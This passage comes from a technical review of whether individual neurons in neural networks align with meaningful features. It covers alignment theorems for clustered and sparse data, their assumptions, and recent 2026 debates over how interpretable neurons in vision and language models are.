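covers all K clusters with probability at least 1 − η. For 1,000 clusters and a 5 per cent risk of missing one, about 9,900 neurons are enough. The earlier calculation for 1,000 sparse features required 50,000, because it counted only neurons with an unusually large starting correlation, whereas here every neuron specialises.

The theorem describes the network while its output is still close to zero. It therefore shows how neurons align with particular clusters, but not whether they stay aligned as the network fits the labels.

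### What one global matrix leaves out

Theorem 2 concerns how many examples different methods need as the number of clusters grows. The centres and predictive directions are as before, but the noise now affects only the predictive coordinates, so every input determines its cluster exactly. All clusters share one function g, which is bounded, non-constant and limited in steepness.

A two-layer network can represent this target by combining pairs of neurons such as

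ReLU(⟨v_c − tμ_c, x⟩) − ReLU(⟨v_c − (t+1)μ_c, x⟩).

In cluster c, ⟨μ_c, x⟩ = 1, and the pair computes a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as ⟨v_c, x⟩ goes from t to t + 1. In any other cluster, ⟨μ_c, x⟩ = 0, so the two neurons return the same number and cancel. Sums of such ramps can approximate g as closely as desired, separately in each cluster.

This construction needs a width and a total squared weight that grow only slightly faster than K. Abedsoltan and colleagues then prove that, among all networks within such limits, the one that best fits K^7 examples has an error that tends to zero as K grows. For 25 clusters, K^7 is about six billion, so the theorem helps explain scaling but doesn't show how much data a real network needs.

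They compare this network with the Recursive Feature Machine, a kernel method that learns a single matrix of important input directions. To give it an advantage, they supply the true matrix, which is the average gradient outer product of the target. Each of the K predictive directions matters equally often, so the matrix weights them equally. It gives the cluster centres no weight, so a kernel that uses exactly this matrix receives no information about the cluster. With 25 clusters, the kernel leaves at least 96 per cent of the variance in the labels unexplained, however many examples there are.

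Adding a small multiple of the identity to the matrix restores the centres, but the kernel still treats all directions within the predictive space alike, so it needs many examples to learn g. The function g can be written as a sum of Hermite polynomials of increasing degree. At degree q, there are on the order of K^q independent polynomials in K coordinates, and a kernel fitted to n examples can capture at most n of them. With K^A examples, it therefore misses the parts of g with degree above A. A bounded function that is not constant has parts of arbitrarily high degree, so no fixed power of K gives enough examples to bring the error to zero.

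The guaranteed gap can be very small, though. For g(t) = sin t and a large number of clusters, the bound implies that K² examples leave at least 15 per cent of the variance unexplained. With K^7 examples, the number in the network's guarantee, the bound falls to about two millionths of the variance.

Theorem 2 concerns the best-fitting network and does not show that gradient descent finds it. It also does not show that this network has specialised neurons, because the paired construction only proves that a good specialised network exists. Theorem 1 cannot supply the missing proof, because it covers only the start of training and its cubic label function is unbounded, which Theorem 2 does not allow.

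### A direction that plain networks miss

Neurons can also fail to learn a direction that affects the label in several clusters. In *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) add a shared direction w_g to data in which each cluster has its own predictive direction. The shared direction affects the label through the same function in every cluster, but its coefficients sum to zero across clusters. In their example, the coefficient is 1 in one cluster, −1 in another and zero in the rest.

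Early in training, a neuron responds in nearly the same way to all the clusters, so the two contributions to its growth along w_g almost cancel. The remaining growth along w_g is about √d times weaker than the growth along the cluster-specific directions. Growth along the cluster-specific directions therefore dominates, and the neuron's correlation with w_g stays at chance level for the rest of training.

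A *mixture of experts* avoids the problem. It consists of several small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each input to some of them. Kawata and colleagues prove that the router learns to separate the clusters when training is divided into phases. Each expert then trains on a single cluster, where nothing cancels the shared direction.

This limits what Abedsoltan and colleagues' result can imply about other clustered data. In Theorem 1, each predictive direction matters in only one cluster, so no other cluster can cancel it. However, both papers find that neurons in a plain network learn cluster-specific directions.

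### Specialised weights and mixed responses

Abedsoltan and colleagues also trained networks with 4,096 neurons to the point where they predicted well, and measured weights and responses separately. The *specialisation score* of neuron j is

S_j = max_c √(⟨w_j, μ_c⟩² + ⟨w_j, v_c⟩²) / ‖w_j‖,

which is the cosine of the angle between its weight vector and the nearest cluster's plane. They call a neuron specialised if S_j is at least 0.9, so that at least 81 per cent of its squared length lies in that plane. For gated neurons, both input vectors must pass for the same cluster.

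The *monosemanticity score* measures how exclusively a specialised neuron responds to its own cluster c. If h_j(x) is the neuron's activation,

M_j = E[h_j² | cluster c] / Σ_r E[h_j² | cluster r].

A neuron that responds equally to all K clusters scores 1/K, and one that responds only to its own scores 1.

The first experiment used 25 clusters in 60 dimensions, with centres and predictive directions along separate axes. The others used 50 clusters in 40 dimensions, with one or three predictive directions per cluster. These directions all lay in the same 20 dimensions, so they overlapped. In every experiment, the clusters were well separated and the networks trained on 500,000 examples. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU, and ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated. The table counts only active neurons, defined as the smallest group that accounts for 99.9 per cent of total importance, measured by the size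 of the weights.

| Data | Activation | Active neurons | Specialised, share of active | Mean monosemanticity of specialised | Specialised with score above ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 clusters, one direction each | ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 0.654 | 65.7% |
| | GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 0.442 | 45.7% |
| | ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 0.945 | 95.6% |
| | SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 0.665 | 71.8% |
| 50 clusters, one direction each | ReLU | 3,332 | 22.2% | 0.969 | 99.5% |
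| | GELU | 502 | 74.6% | 0.660 | 65.4% |
| | ReGLU | 399 | 75.3% | 0.985 | 99.2% |
| | SwiGLU | 692 | 39.9% | 0.655 | 68.9% |
| 50 clusters, three directions each | ReLU | 3,378 | 24.3% | 0.981 | 99.8% |
| | GELU | 1,068 | 70.6% | 0.718 | 79.8% |
| | ReGLU | 387 | 95.2% | 0.996 | 100.0% |
| | SwiGLU | 483 | 63.1% | 0.588 | 56.7% |

Chance cannot explain these shares. The researchers randomised each active neuron's direction within the space of centres and within the space of predictive directions, keeping the length of its component in each space. Almost none of the randomised neurons reached a score of 0.9.

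The shares of specialised neurons depend heavily on how many neurons are active. With 25 clusters, the ReLU network has about 610 specialised neurons and the GELU network about 335, even though the GELU share is five times as high. Most active ReLU neurons do not specialise even by a generous standard, since about two thirds score below 0.7, which means that less than half of their squared length lies in any one cluster's plane. Removing the inactive neurons and refitting the output weights preserved the ReLU network's accuracy, but the test kept all the active neurons, so it does not show how much the specialised minority contributes.

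The comparison with kernel methods adds to the evidence against a single global subspace. With one or two clusters, the Recursive Feature Machine did about as well as the networks. As the number of clusters grew, its advantage over a kernel with no learned features shrank, while the networks outperformed both. With enough data, the networks also beat fixed kernels fitted separately to each true cluster, although the networks were not given the cluster labels.

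A neuron whose weights specialise in one cluster can still respond to others, and this is clearest with GELU. With 25 clusters, more than three quarters of the active GELU neurons specialise, but on average 56 per cent of a specialised neuron's activation energy (its mean squared activation, summed over clusters) comes from the other 24 clusters. The average score, which is the share from the neuron's own cluster, is therefore 0.44. This is eleven times the uniform level of 0.04, so these neurons still favour their own cluster.

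The specialisation score ignores the bias and how the weight vector divides its length between the centre and the predictive direction, both of which affect the response. The following ReLU neurons all have a perfect specialisation score. The monosemanticity scores assume 25 clusters arranged as in the first experiment and ignore the small noise around the centres.

| Weight vector | Threshold | Specialisation | Monosemanticity |
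|---|---|---|---|
| v_c | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 3μ_c + v_c | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 3μ_c + v_c | 2 | 1 | 0.93 |

The first neuron responds to the coordinate along v_c, which varies equally in every cluster but predicts the label in only one. Adding the centre makes the neuron respond more strongly to inputs from its own cluster, and the threshold then suppresses most of its responses to inputs from other clusters.

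In Theorem 1, the neurons have no threshold and the clusters overlap, so even perfectly specialised neurons are hardly selective. By symmetry, half of them end up with a positive component along their cluster's centre and half with a negative one. The first half fire on 68 per cent of inputs from their own cluster and the second half on 32 per cent. Both groups fire on 50 per cent of inputs from any other cluster. With 25 clusters, their monosemanticity scores would be about 0.08 and 0.02 respectively.

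Mixed responses don't necessarily harm the network's predictions, because later weights can combine them. In the construction for Theorem 2, each neuron of a pair fires on about half the inputs from other clusters, but the pair's outputs cancel on those inputs. Accuracy in the experiments did not follow either score. SwiGLU had the lowest test error in both experiments with one direction per cluster, although ReGLU's specialised neurons were far more selective.

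Abedsoltan and colleagues found that cluster identity can also be recovered from many neurons together. They froze trained ReLU networks and recorded each active neuron's share of the response to each input. They then grouped inputs with similar patterns of shares, specifying only the number of clusters in advance. Recursive Feature Machines fitted separately to each group performed better than a single one fitted to all the data, and nearly as well as those fitted to the true clusters.

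## Which assumptions the alignment theorems depend on

The theorem of Abedsoltan and colleagues applies only while the network's output is close to zero. The proofs of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Wen and Li cover a much longer period of training, but they require a very large number of features, thresholds that rise on a set schedule, and features that occur independently. Some of these conditions only shorten the proofs, but without others the neurons would not end up aligned with the features.

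### How wide a layer the proofs need

Alignment starts from winning neurons, so every feature needs at least one. With d = 1,000 features and d^1.01 (1,072) neurons, an average of 0.2 neurons per feature start above the higher of Allen-Zhu and Li's two informal levels. Of these neurons, 18 per cent correlate too strongly with another feature, and half of the rest have the wrong sign. That leaves an average of 0.08 surely lucky neurons per feature, so about 920 features would have none.

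At these levels, about 130,000 neurons would give a 95 per cent chance that every feature has a surely lucky neuron. However, the formal proof raises the levels as the layer widens, which keeps the number of potentially lucky neurons small. The average number of surely lucky neurons per feature is then roughly

0.4 d^(γc_0/2) / √((2 + 2c_0 − γc_0) log d),

where the width is d^(1+c_0) and γ is at most 0.1. The numerator grows faster than the denominator, but only at enormous sizes. For d = 1,000, the average stays near 0.1 at every width up to a million neurons. With d^1.01 neurons and γ = 0.1, it reaches one only when d has more than 5,000 digits.

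Other parts of the proof also need a large d. Γ is the chance that the rest of the input contributes more than a small fixed fraction of the threshold. If we set the unspecified constant to 1, Γ starts at about 20 per cent for d = 1,000. The lemma then guarantees only that a lucky neuron fires on at least 60 per cent of inputs that contain its feature at full strength, and at most 40 per cent of those that contain it with the opposite sign. Reducing Γ to 1 per cent would take about 10^195 features. Allen-Zhu and Li also use factors of log log log d to outweigh arbitrarily large constants, but this factor is only 0.66 at d = 1,000.

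Neurons may still align in much smaller layers. Chen and colleagues' autoencoders needed only a tiny fraction of the width given by their formula, which assumes that neurons train independently. The sparse coding proofs also rely on this independence early in training.

### Thresholds that follow a schedule

Both sparse coding proofs need a positive threshold b. With b = 0, Allen-Zhu and Li's paired ReLUs are linear and every neuron responds to every input. Early in training, all neurons would then receive the same update, roughly along Mw⋆, and would turn towards that dense direction whatever their starting weights. In Wen and Li's training, neurons without a positive threshold would keep their initial random mix of features.

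The schedules also use information that a training algorithm would not normally have. Allen-Zhu and Li's schedule depends on k, the number of features per input, because it stops raising the threshold at 1/k^0.5001, just below the weakest occurrence of a feature.

They defend the choice in three ways. First, they say gradient descent would raise a trainable bias until it removed the noise, provided the noise includes large enough spikes along the features, but they omit the proof because it is much more complicated. Second, they note that a rising threshold makes neurons fire on fewer inputs, as they observed in an image classifier during ordinary training. Third, they argue that clean training adds the dense mixture even with well-tuned biases. This last argument supports their conclusion that clean training leaves networks open to attack, since a helpful threshold makes that conclusion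 harder to reach, but it does not support the claim that training aligns neurons by itself.

Wen and Li saw the bias rise in synthetic experiments. They set it by a schedule instead of training it because the growth of a trained bias would depend on the balance between positive and negative examples, which would complicate the second stage of their proof.

*Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (2018) comes closer to a learned bias, because its update rule for the bias is a simplified version of the gradient. If the weight vectors are a distance δ from their features and k features are active, the threshold must lie between δ and 1 − 2δ√k. A lower threshold would let absent features through, and a higher one could block a feature that is present. The threshold must shrink as the weights improve. The rule starts it at 1/log n, where n is the number of input dimensions, and multiplies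 it by a constant slightly below 1 at each step.

With nine active features, however, the permitted range is empty unless δ is at most 1/7, which for unit vectors means a cosine of at least 0.99. The proof therefore needs weights that are already close to the features. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses gradient training of the biases with the weights fixed. This training amounts to least squares until a neuron switches on or off for some training input. Neither result covers gradient descent that trains weights and biases together from a random start.

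Alignment does not need a threshold in other tasks. The neurons in Abedsoltan and colleagues' model have no biases, but each still turns towards one cluster because the cubic label function makes larger correlations grow disproportionately fast.

### Perpendicular, independent and equally common features

Perpendicular features simplify the growth rules because adding M_k to the weights doesn't change their correlation with a different feature M_j. Allen-Zhu and Li state without proof that their results extend to features with small overlaps. An older theorem by Arora and colleagues allows such overlaps, but it assumes a warm start, where the initial weights are already close to the features.

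Independence matters more. In Wen and Li's first stage, a neuron's correlation with feature j grows at the rate

dc_j/dt = Σ_k E[z_j z_k] c_k,

if we ignore the penalty on large weights. Independent coefficients leave only the term with k = j. Suppose instead that the coefficients of features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.1. Then c_1 + c_2 grows at 1.1 times the usual rate and c_1 − c_2 at 0.9 times. In the earlier example with a million coordinates, this stage multiplies a typical feature correlation by about 32,000. A neuron that began with some of feature 1 and none of feature 2 would finish the stage with 78 per cent as much of feature 2 as of feature 1. Even weakly correlated features can therefore pull a neuron towards their sum.

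Unequal feature frequencies cause a similar problem. If one feature were 10 per cent rarer than the rest, its correlations would fall behind by a factor of 2.8 during the same stage. A typical winner starts with a lead of only about a tenth, so almost no neuron would align with the rare feature. Wen and Li avoid this by assuming that all features have the same distribution.

Supervised training tolerates more variation between features. Early in training, the labels add a roughly constant amount at each step to a neuron's correlation with a feature it aligns with, instead of multiplying that correlation, so differences in frequency do not compound. Allen-Zhu and Li allow the features' frequencies and their effects on the label to differ by constant factors. The threshold only has to rise more slowly than the neurons' correlations with the slowest-growing feature.

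### Features that correlate with the label but do not determine it

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied inputs made of 1s and −1s. In one experiment, the label was the product of ten coordinates, which they call the core feature. The spurious feature, the product of four other coordinates, matched the label in 90 per cent of examples. When they trained a network with 100 hidden neurons, the neurons split into two groups. Almost all neurons that had learned the spurious coordinates kept them, while the others gradually came to favour the core coordinates. Deeper networks behaved the same way.

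In image tasks, the researchers could not read the features from the weights, so they retrained the last layer twice, once to predict each feature. Few neurons had large output weights both times, which suggests that the neurons were similarly split between the two features.

The spurious feature slows learning of the core feature. Let λ be the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. For a network that has learned only the spurious feature, the best output is log(λ/(1 − λ)) times that feature. This output is right on most examples, so the gradient along the core coordinates falls to 4λ(1 − λ) times its usual size, which is 36 per cent for λ = 0.9 and 4 per cent for λ = 0.99. Even at 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, but the spurious neurons remained. When λ was about 0.6, the network gradually lost the spurious feature.

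Qiu and colleagues derive the slowdown by assuming that separate neurons handle the two features, and they expect this separation to be hard to prove. Their neurons specialise in a group of coordinates, which is weaker than aligning with a single direction. Still, the experiments suggest that neurons can specialise when features are strongly correlated. They also show that a specialised neuron need not represent what determines the label.

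### Directions recovered late in training

Early alignment may not last, and it can lead the network to a poor solution, as in Boursier and Flammarion's example. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) notes that features learned early need not correspond to any class, and that the network may still misclassify some training examples.

Zhou and Ge prove that neurons can also align at the end of training. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian and that a small ReLU network, the teacher, generates the labels. The teacher's weight vectors lie in an r-dimensional subspace. No two may be nearly parallel or nearly opposite, though they need not be perpendicular. The second-order part of the target must cover the whole subspace, as in Damian and colleagues' theorem.

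The training method has three stages:

1. One large gradient step moves the student network's neurons into the subspace. With enough neurons, at least one lands close to each teacher direction.
2. The directions stay fixed while a convex optimisation chooses how strongly to use each neuron. A penalty on total strength concentrates the weight on neurons near the teacher's directions.
3. Gradient descent trains both layers, and the penalty on large weights halves after each round.

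As the error tends to zero, every student neuron either lines up exactly with a teacher neuron, up to sign, or vanishes. Without the penalty, two similar neurons with opposite output weights could cancel each other and keep wrong directions without affecting the output.

In Zhou and Ge's theorem, neurons align with the teacher's individual directions, and the required width depends only on the teacher, not on the target error ε. A network that learned only the subspace spanned by those directions, with its neurons pointing randomly within it, would need on the order of (1/ε)^O(r) neurons to reach error ε.

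The second stage is included to bring the network close enough to a solution for the final argument to work. Zhou and Ge describe convergence between the early and final stages as an open problem when both layers train together. The final stage also requires a step size of order at most λ^12/d³, where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, d = 1,000 and the constant set to 1, that is 10^−21.

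### Label noise in place of small starting weights

Most of these proofs start from very small weights, because larger ones can leave training in the lazy regime. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that noisy labels can get a network out of that regime. The paper studies the linear network aᵀWx and randomly adds σ to the label or subtracts it at every training step.

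With infinitely small steps, gradient descent would keep ‖w_i‖² − a_i² constant for each neuron, where a_i is its output weight. Finite steps change this difference by

−η² · error² · (⟨w_i, x⟩² − a_i²‖x‖²).

The output weights start small, so the bracket is usually positive and the input weights shrink. Label noise keeps the error from falling to zero, so the shrinking continues. Zhang and colleagues prove that every neuron eventually moves further than lazy training allows.

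Once every input weight vector and output weight has a size of at most √η, every neuron's cosine with θ⋆, the direction that determines the labels, rises in absolute value to at least 1 minus a term of order √η log(1/η). This happens because the weights are so small that the updates soon exceed their starting values, and the updates to all neurons point mainly along θ⋆.

The proof has a gap between the two phases. In a simplified model where the output weights jump at random, the average squared length of the input weights falls to √η. For η = 0.0001, the typical length is therefore 0.1, but the alignment result requires at most 0.01. The alignment result also assumes ordinary gradient descent without label noise. Its formal conditions also require an extremely small step size, at most 1/C^96 for a sufficiently large constant C, which would be about 10^−29 even if C were only 2.

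In an experiment with 64 photographs, an image classifier trained without label noise behaved much like its linear approximation. With label noise, it trained differently and its first-layer weights shrank. This supports the account of how networks leave the lazy regime, but the alignment theorem covers only the case where neurons have a single direction to learn, so it cannot show how different neurons come to represent different features.

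### More than one hidden layer

The neuron-level theorems discussed here all concern networks with one hidden layer. A second hidden layer would receive the first layer's outputs, whose distribution changes throughout training. Those outputs would also not be independent, because in a layer of 130,000 neurons, each of the 1,000 features would have about ten surely lucky neurons at the informal levels, and these would tend to fire together. The first layer's updates would also depend on the changing weights above it, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li fix all output weights at 1.

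Wen and Li think learning from a hierarchical data model would require deeper networks, and leave this as an open problem. Allen-Zhu and Li also hope to extend their theory to several layers, each of which might purify its own features. Zhou and Ge cite two 2024 analyses of three-layer networks, by Nichani and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, among studies of what early training achieves.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues' exact formula for WᵀW applies to layers inside deep networks but does not describe individual neurons. The theorems in the table do not apply directly to transformers, because many transformers have gated neurons and attention mixes information from different positions in the text.

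| Theorem | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Perpendicular, independent features; labels; scheduled threshold; small starting weights | Every feature gets a neuron whose cosine with it tends to 1, plus a small dense mixture |
| Wen and Li | Perpendicular, independent, equally common features; RandomMask; scheduled threshold | Every feature gets its own neuron, with little noise |
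| Damian and colleagues | Gaussian inputs; second-order part covers the subspace; one large step | The layer finds the subspace, but not particular directions within it |
| Abedsoltan and colleagues | Equally common clusters; perpendicular directions; cubic labels; tiny starting weights | Early in training, each neuron turns towards one cluster's plane |
| Chen and colleagues | Sparse, nearly perpendicular features that rarely occur together; very wide autoencoder | Every feature gets an autoencoder neuron |
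| Zhou and Ge | Gaussian inputs; small ReLU teacher; separated directions; three-stage training | Every neuron that remains matches a teacher direction, up to sign |
| Zhang and colleagues | Linear network; one target direction; very small weights when alignment begins | All neurons align with the same direction |

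## What neurons in trained vision and language models turn out to do

Researchers have no ground-truth features to compare with the neurons in trained vision and language models, so they look at what makes a neuron fire, what it adds to the rest of the network, or how many neurons the network needs for a given input. For years most of this evidence suggested that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but in 2026 several groups disputed that conclusion.

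### Cats, cars and V shapes

The best-known mixed neuron, in the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1, responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a second case from the same network, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature among unrelated neurons so that later layers could recover it, and they used this circuit to introduce the idea of superposition. Almost no neuron in InceptionV1's last layer had an obvious description.

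Neurons in language models looked no more interpretable. *Towards Monosemanticity* scored the neurons of a small model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A 2023 OpenAI project to explain neurons automatically found about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, worked on both *Zoom In* and the OpenAI project. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he withdrew the earlier interpretation. He argues that researchers misread the classic examples, partly because their tools were weak.

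The Chinese technology journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains how researchers misread the cat and car neuron. They used to identify what a neuron responds to by synthesising an image that activates it as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, so the synthetic images showed whiskers and fur even when something else activated the neuron. Cammarata's team kept the synthesis close to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked at the images that suppress the neuron most.

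With both changes, the neuron looks like a detector of V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The supposed dog neurons in the second case respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, which helps in recognising cars as well as dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron recovers the car from the combination, although *Zoom In* had supposed that one did, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

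"V shape" is a better label than "cats and cars" because it also covers the flames and the fireboat. But with enough ingenuity, people can find a shared shape in almost any set of images they have already seen. A stronger test would fix the label first and then use it to predict the neuron's response to new images.

### Better layers and smaller layers

Cammarata attributes much of the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1's last layer to the model's architecture. He trained versions of InceptionV1 with the kind of architectural improvements that later designs used to help deep layers learn, keeping the same model size and training data. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. A single neuron in a small version might respond to many kinds of car, while large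 versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

If superposition were a general response to a shortage of neurons, an extreme shortage should produce it. To test this, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to 高, all ten neurons remained interpretable but covered a wider range of features. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two neurons covered the various round shapes.

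The apparent conflict between this result and the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues disappears if networks merge related features where they can. The toy networks packed unrelated features together when they ran out of room. They had to restore each feature separately, and the features had nothing in common, so a coarser category would have been useless. Curves at different angles resemble one another, and a detector for all of them still helps to recognise objects. A layer of curve detectors is weaker evidence of what a network does when it needs many fine distinctions between unrelated things.

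### A small circuit for subject-verb agreement

In January 2026, before Cammarata's essay, Arora and colleagues questioned the belief that neurons are a poor unit for studying language models. They asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose the right form of a verb. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, it should score "have" higher than "has". They measured the model's preference as the difference between the two scores.

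To find the neurons responsible, they switched the subject of each sentence from singular to plural, or the reverse, and compared the two versions. For every neuron, they multiplied the change in its activation between the two sentences by an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects the preference. They ranked the neurons by this product on 300 pairs, then tested the top ones on 40 others by keeping those neurons active and fixing the rest at their average activation over the data.

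Two scores summarise the outcome. *Faithfulness* is the share of the original preference that remains when only the chosen neurons are active, where 0 is the result with every neuron fixed and 1 is the full model's result. *Completeness* is measured on the same scale, but with the chosen neurons fixed and the others active, so a good circuit scores close to 0. Suppose the full model's preference for "have" is 4 points, and fixing every neuron reduces it to 0. If the preference is 3.8 points with only the circuit active and 0.2 points with only the circuit fixed, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

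About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons of this kind were enough to control its choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder latents were no smaller.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they treated the entries of an MLP layer's output vector as the neurons. A transformer's MLP layer first computes its neurons' activations, then combines them linearly into that output vector. Unlike the activations, the output entries are not a privileged basis. Using the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

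The same method also worked on a task that required going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as city to state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer.

### A smaller share but a larger number

Arora and colleagues studied narrow tasks, while Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons a model needs for text in general. Their paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which chooses experts separately for each token (a word or piece of a word). In each layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.

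*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply posted on 28 November, tested whether this holds elsewhere. It allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every neuron is available for every token, and six were mixtures of experts.

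In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many for each token.

| Dense family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
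| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The figure for Goodfire's own model also depends on which neurons one counts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts that the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. inneratom-ai calculate that the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers this to 12 per cent for the same rise in loss.

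For Arora and colleagues, 200 neurons can suffice, while a model of similar size needs over 100,000 in the loss test, because their subject-verb agreement task is much narrower. It involves one choice between two words, and the neurons outside the circuit keep their average activations, which preserve what the test sentences have in common. The loss test sets the other neurons to zero and requires the model to predict every next token in ordinary text, which draws on grammar, topic, style and facts at once. An explanation of one choice can therefore involve few neurons even if fully explaining a single prediction would take hundreds of thousands.

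Neither number measures whether the neurons have clear meanings. A network could rely on a few neurons per token that each respond to a mix of unrelated things, or on many that are all easy to label. The reply's title is broader than its evidence so far, and inneratom-ai plan a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's claims about meaning.

inneratom-ai also found that neurons in mixtures of experts looked unusually selective, with their strongest activations falling on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sent to their expert. In two models, it replaced the router's grouping of tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. This may not be true of Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

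### What makes a neuron fire

The neurons in recent language models can have negative as well as positive activations, and Cammarata treats each sign, which he calls a *pole*, separately. From preliminary audits of when neurons fire in Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and between 2 and 4 per cent are not yet understood.

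He warns against taking the number too precisely, because it depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation the researcher considers. For example, a neuron that fires most strongly on the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, so it has several related jobs unless the threshold is strict enough to exclude the weak activations. When he looked only at strong activations in smaller samples, about 97 per cent of poles were not arbitrary mixtures, a weaker standard than having a single job.

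Imperfect tools can also make a neuron appear to respond to unrelated things when it doesn't. When the Titanic neuron fired for seemingly unrelated reasons, it was often predicting the word "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron that responds to one concept starts responding to a neighbouring one, and from there to the next. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron mixed unrelated things. If he is right, the concepts that share a neuron are connected, and a researcher can trace the connection. Under superposition, a network combines concepts because they rarely interfere, so a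 researcher can learn almost nothing about their meaning from the grouping.

Several researchers were unconvinced, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that the field can explain less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture. Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

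Tigges and colleagues ran a more systematic test. They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these connections into *modes*, each a distinct role. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. The rest usually had a few. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. The paper includes baselines with random directions, because arbitrary combinations of neurons might also look orderly under this analysis.

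AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model that read only the description could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage, as opposed to random text, with 95 per cent accuracy.
- **Simulation.** The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones that a model predicted from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could undo.
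- **Synthesis.** A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

These tests guard against labels invented after seeing the examples, because a poor label would fail to predict the neuron's behaviour. The detection test is fairly easy to pass, though. Random text is seldom about Colorado, so even a vague label such as "American places" would do well. The simulation test is harder because the prediction has to be right for each token and good enough for the rest of the model to use.

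The evidence that neurons align with meaningful features is strongest at extreme activations. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions of neurons are also most accurate in those ranges.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a similar limit when they compared neurons with the features of *transcoders*, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using a few active units at a time. They tested whether a judge could tell the inputs that activate one unit from those that activate another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activations.

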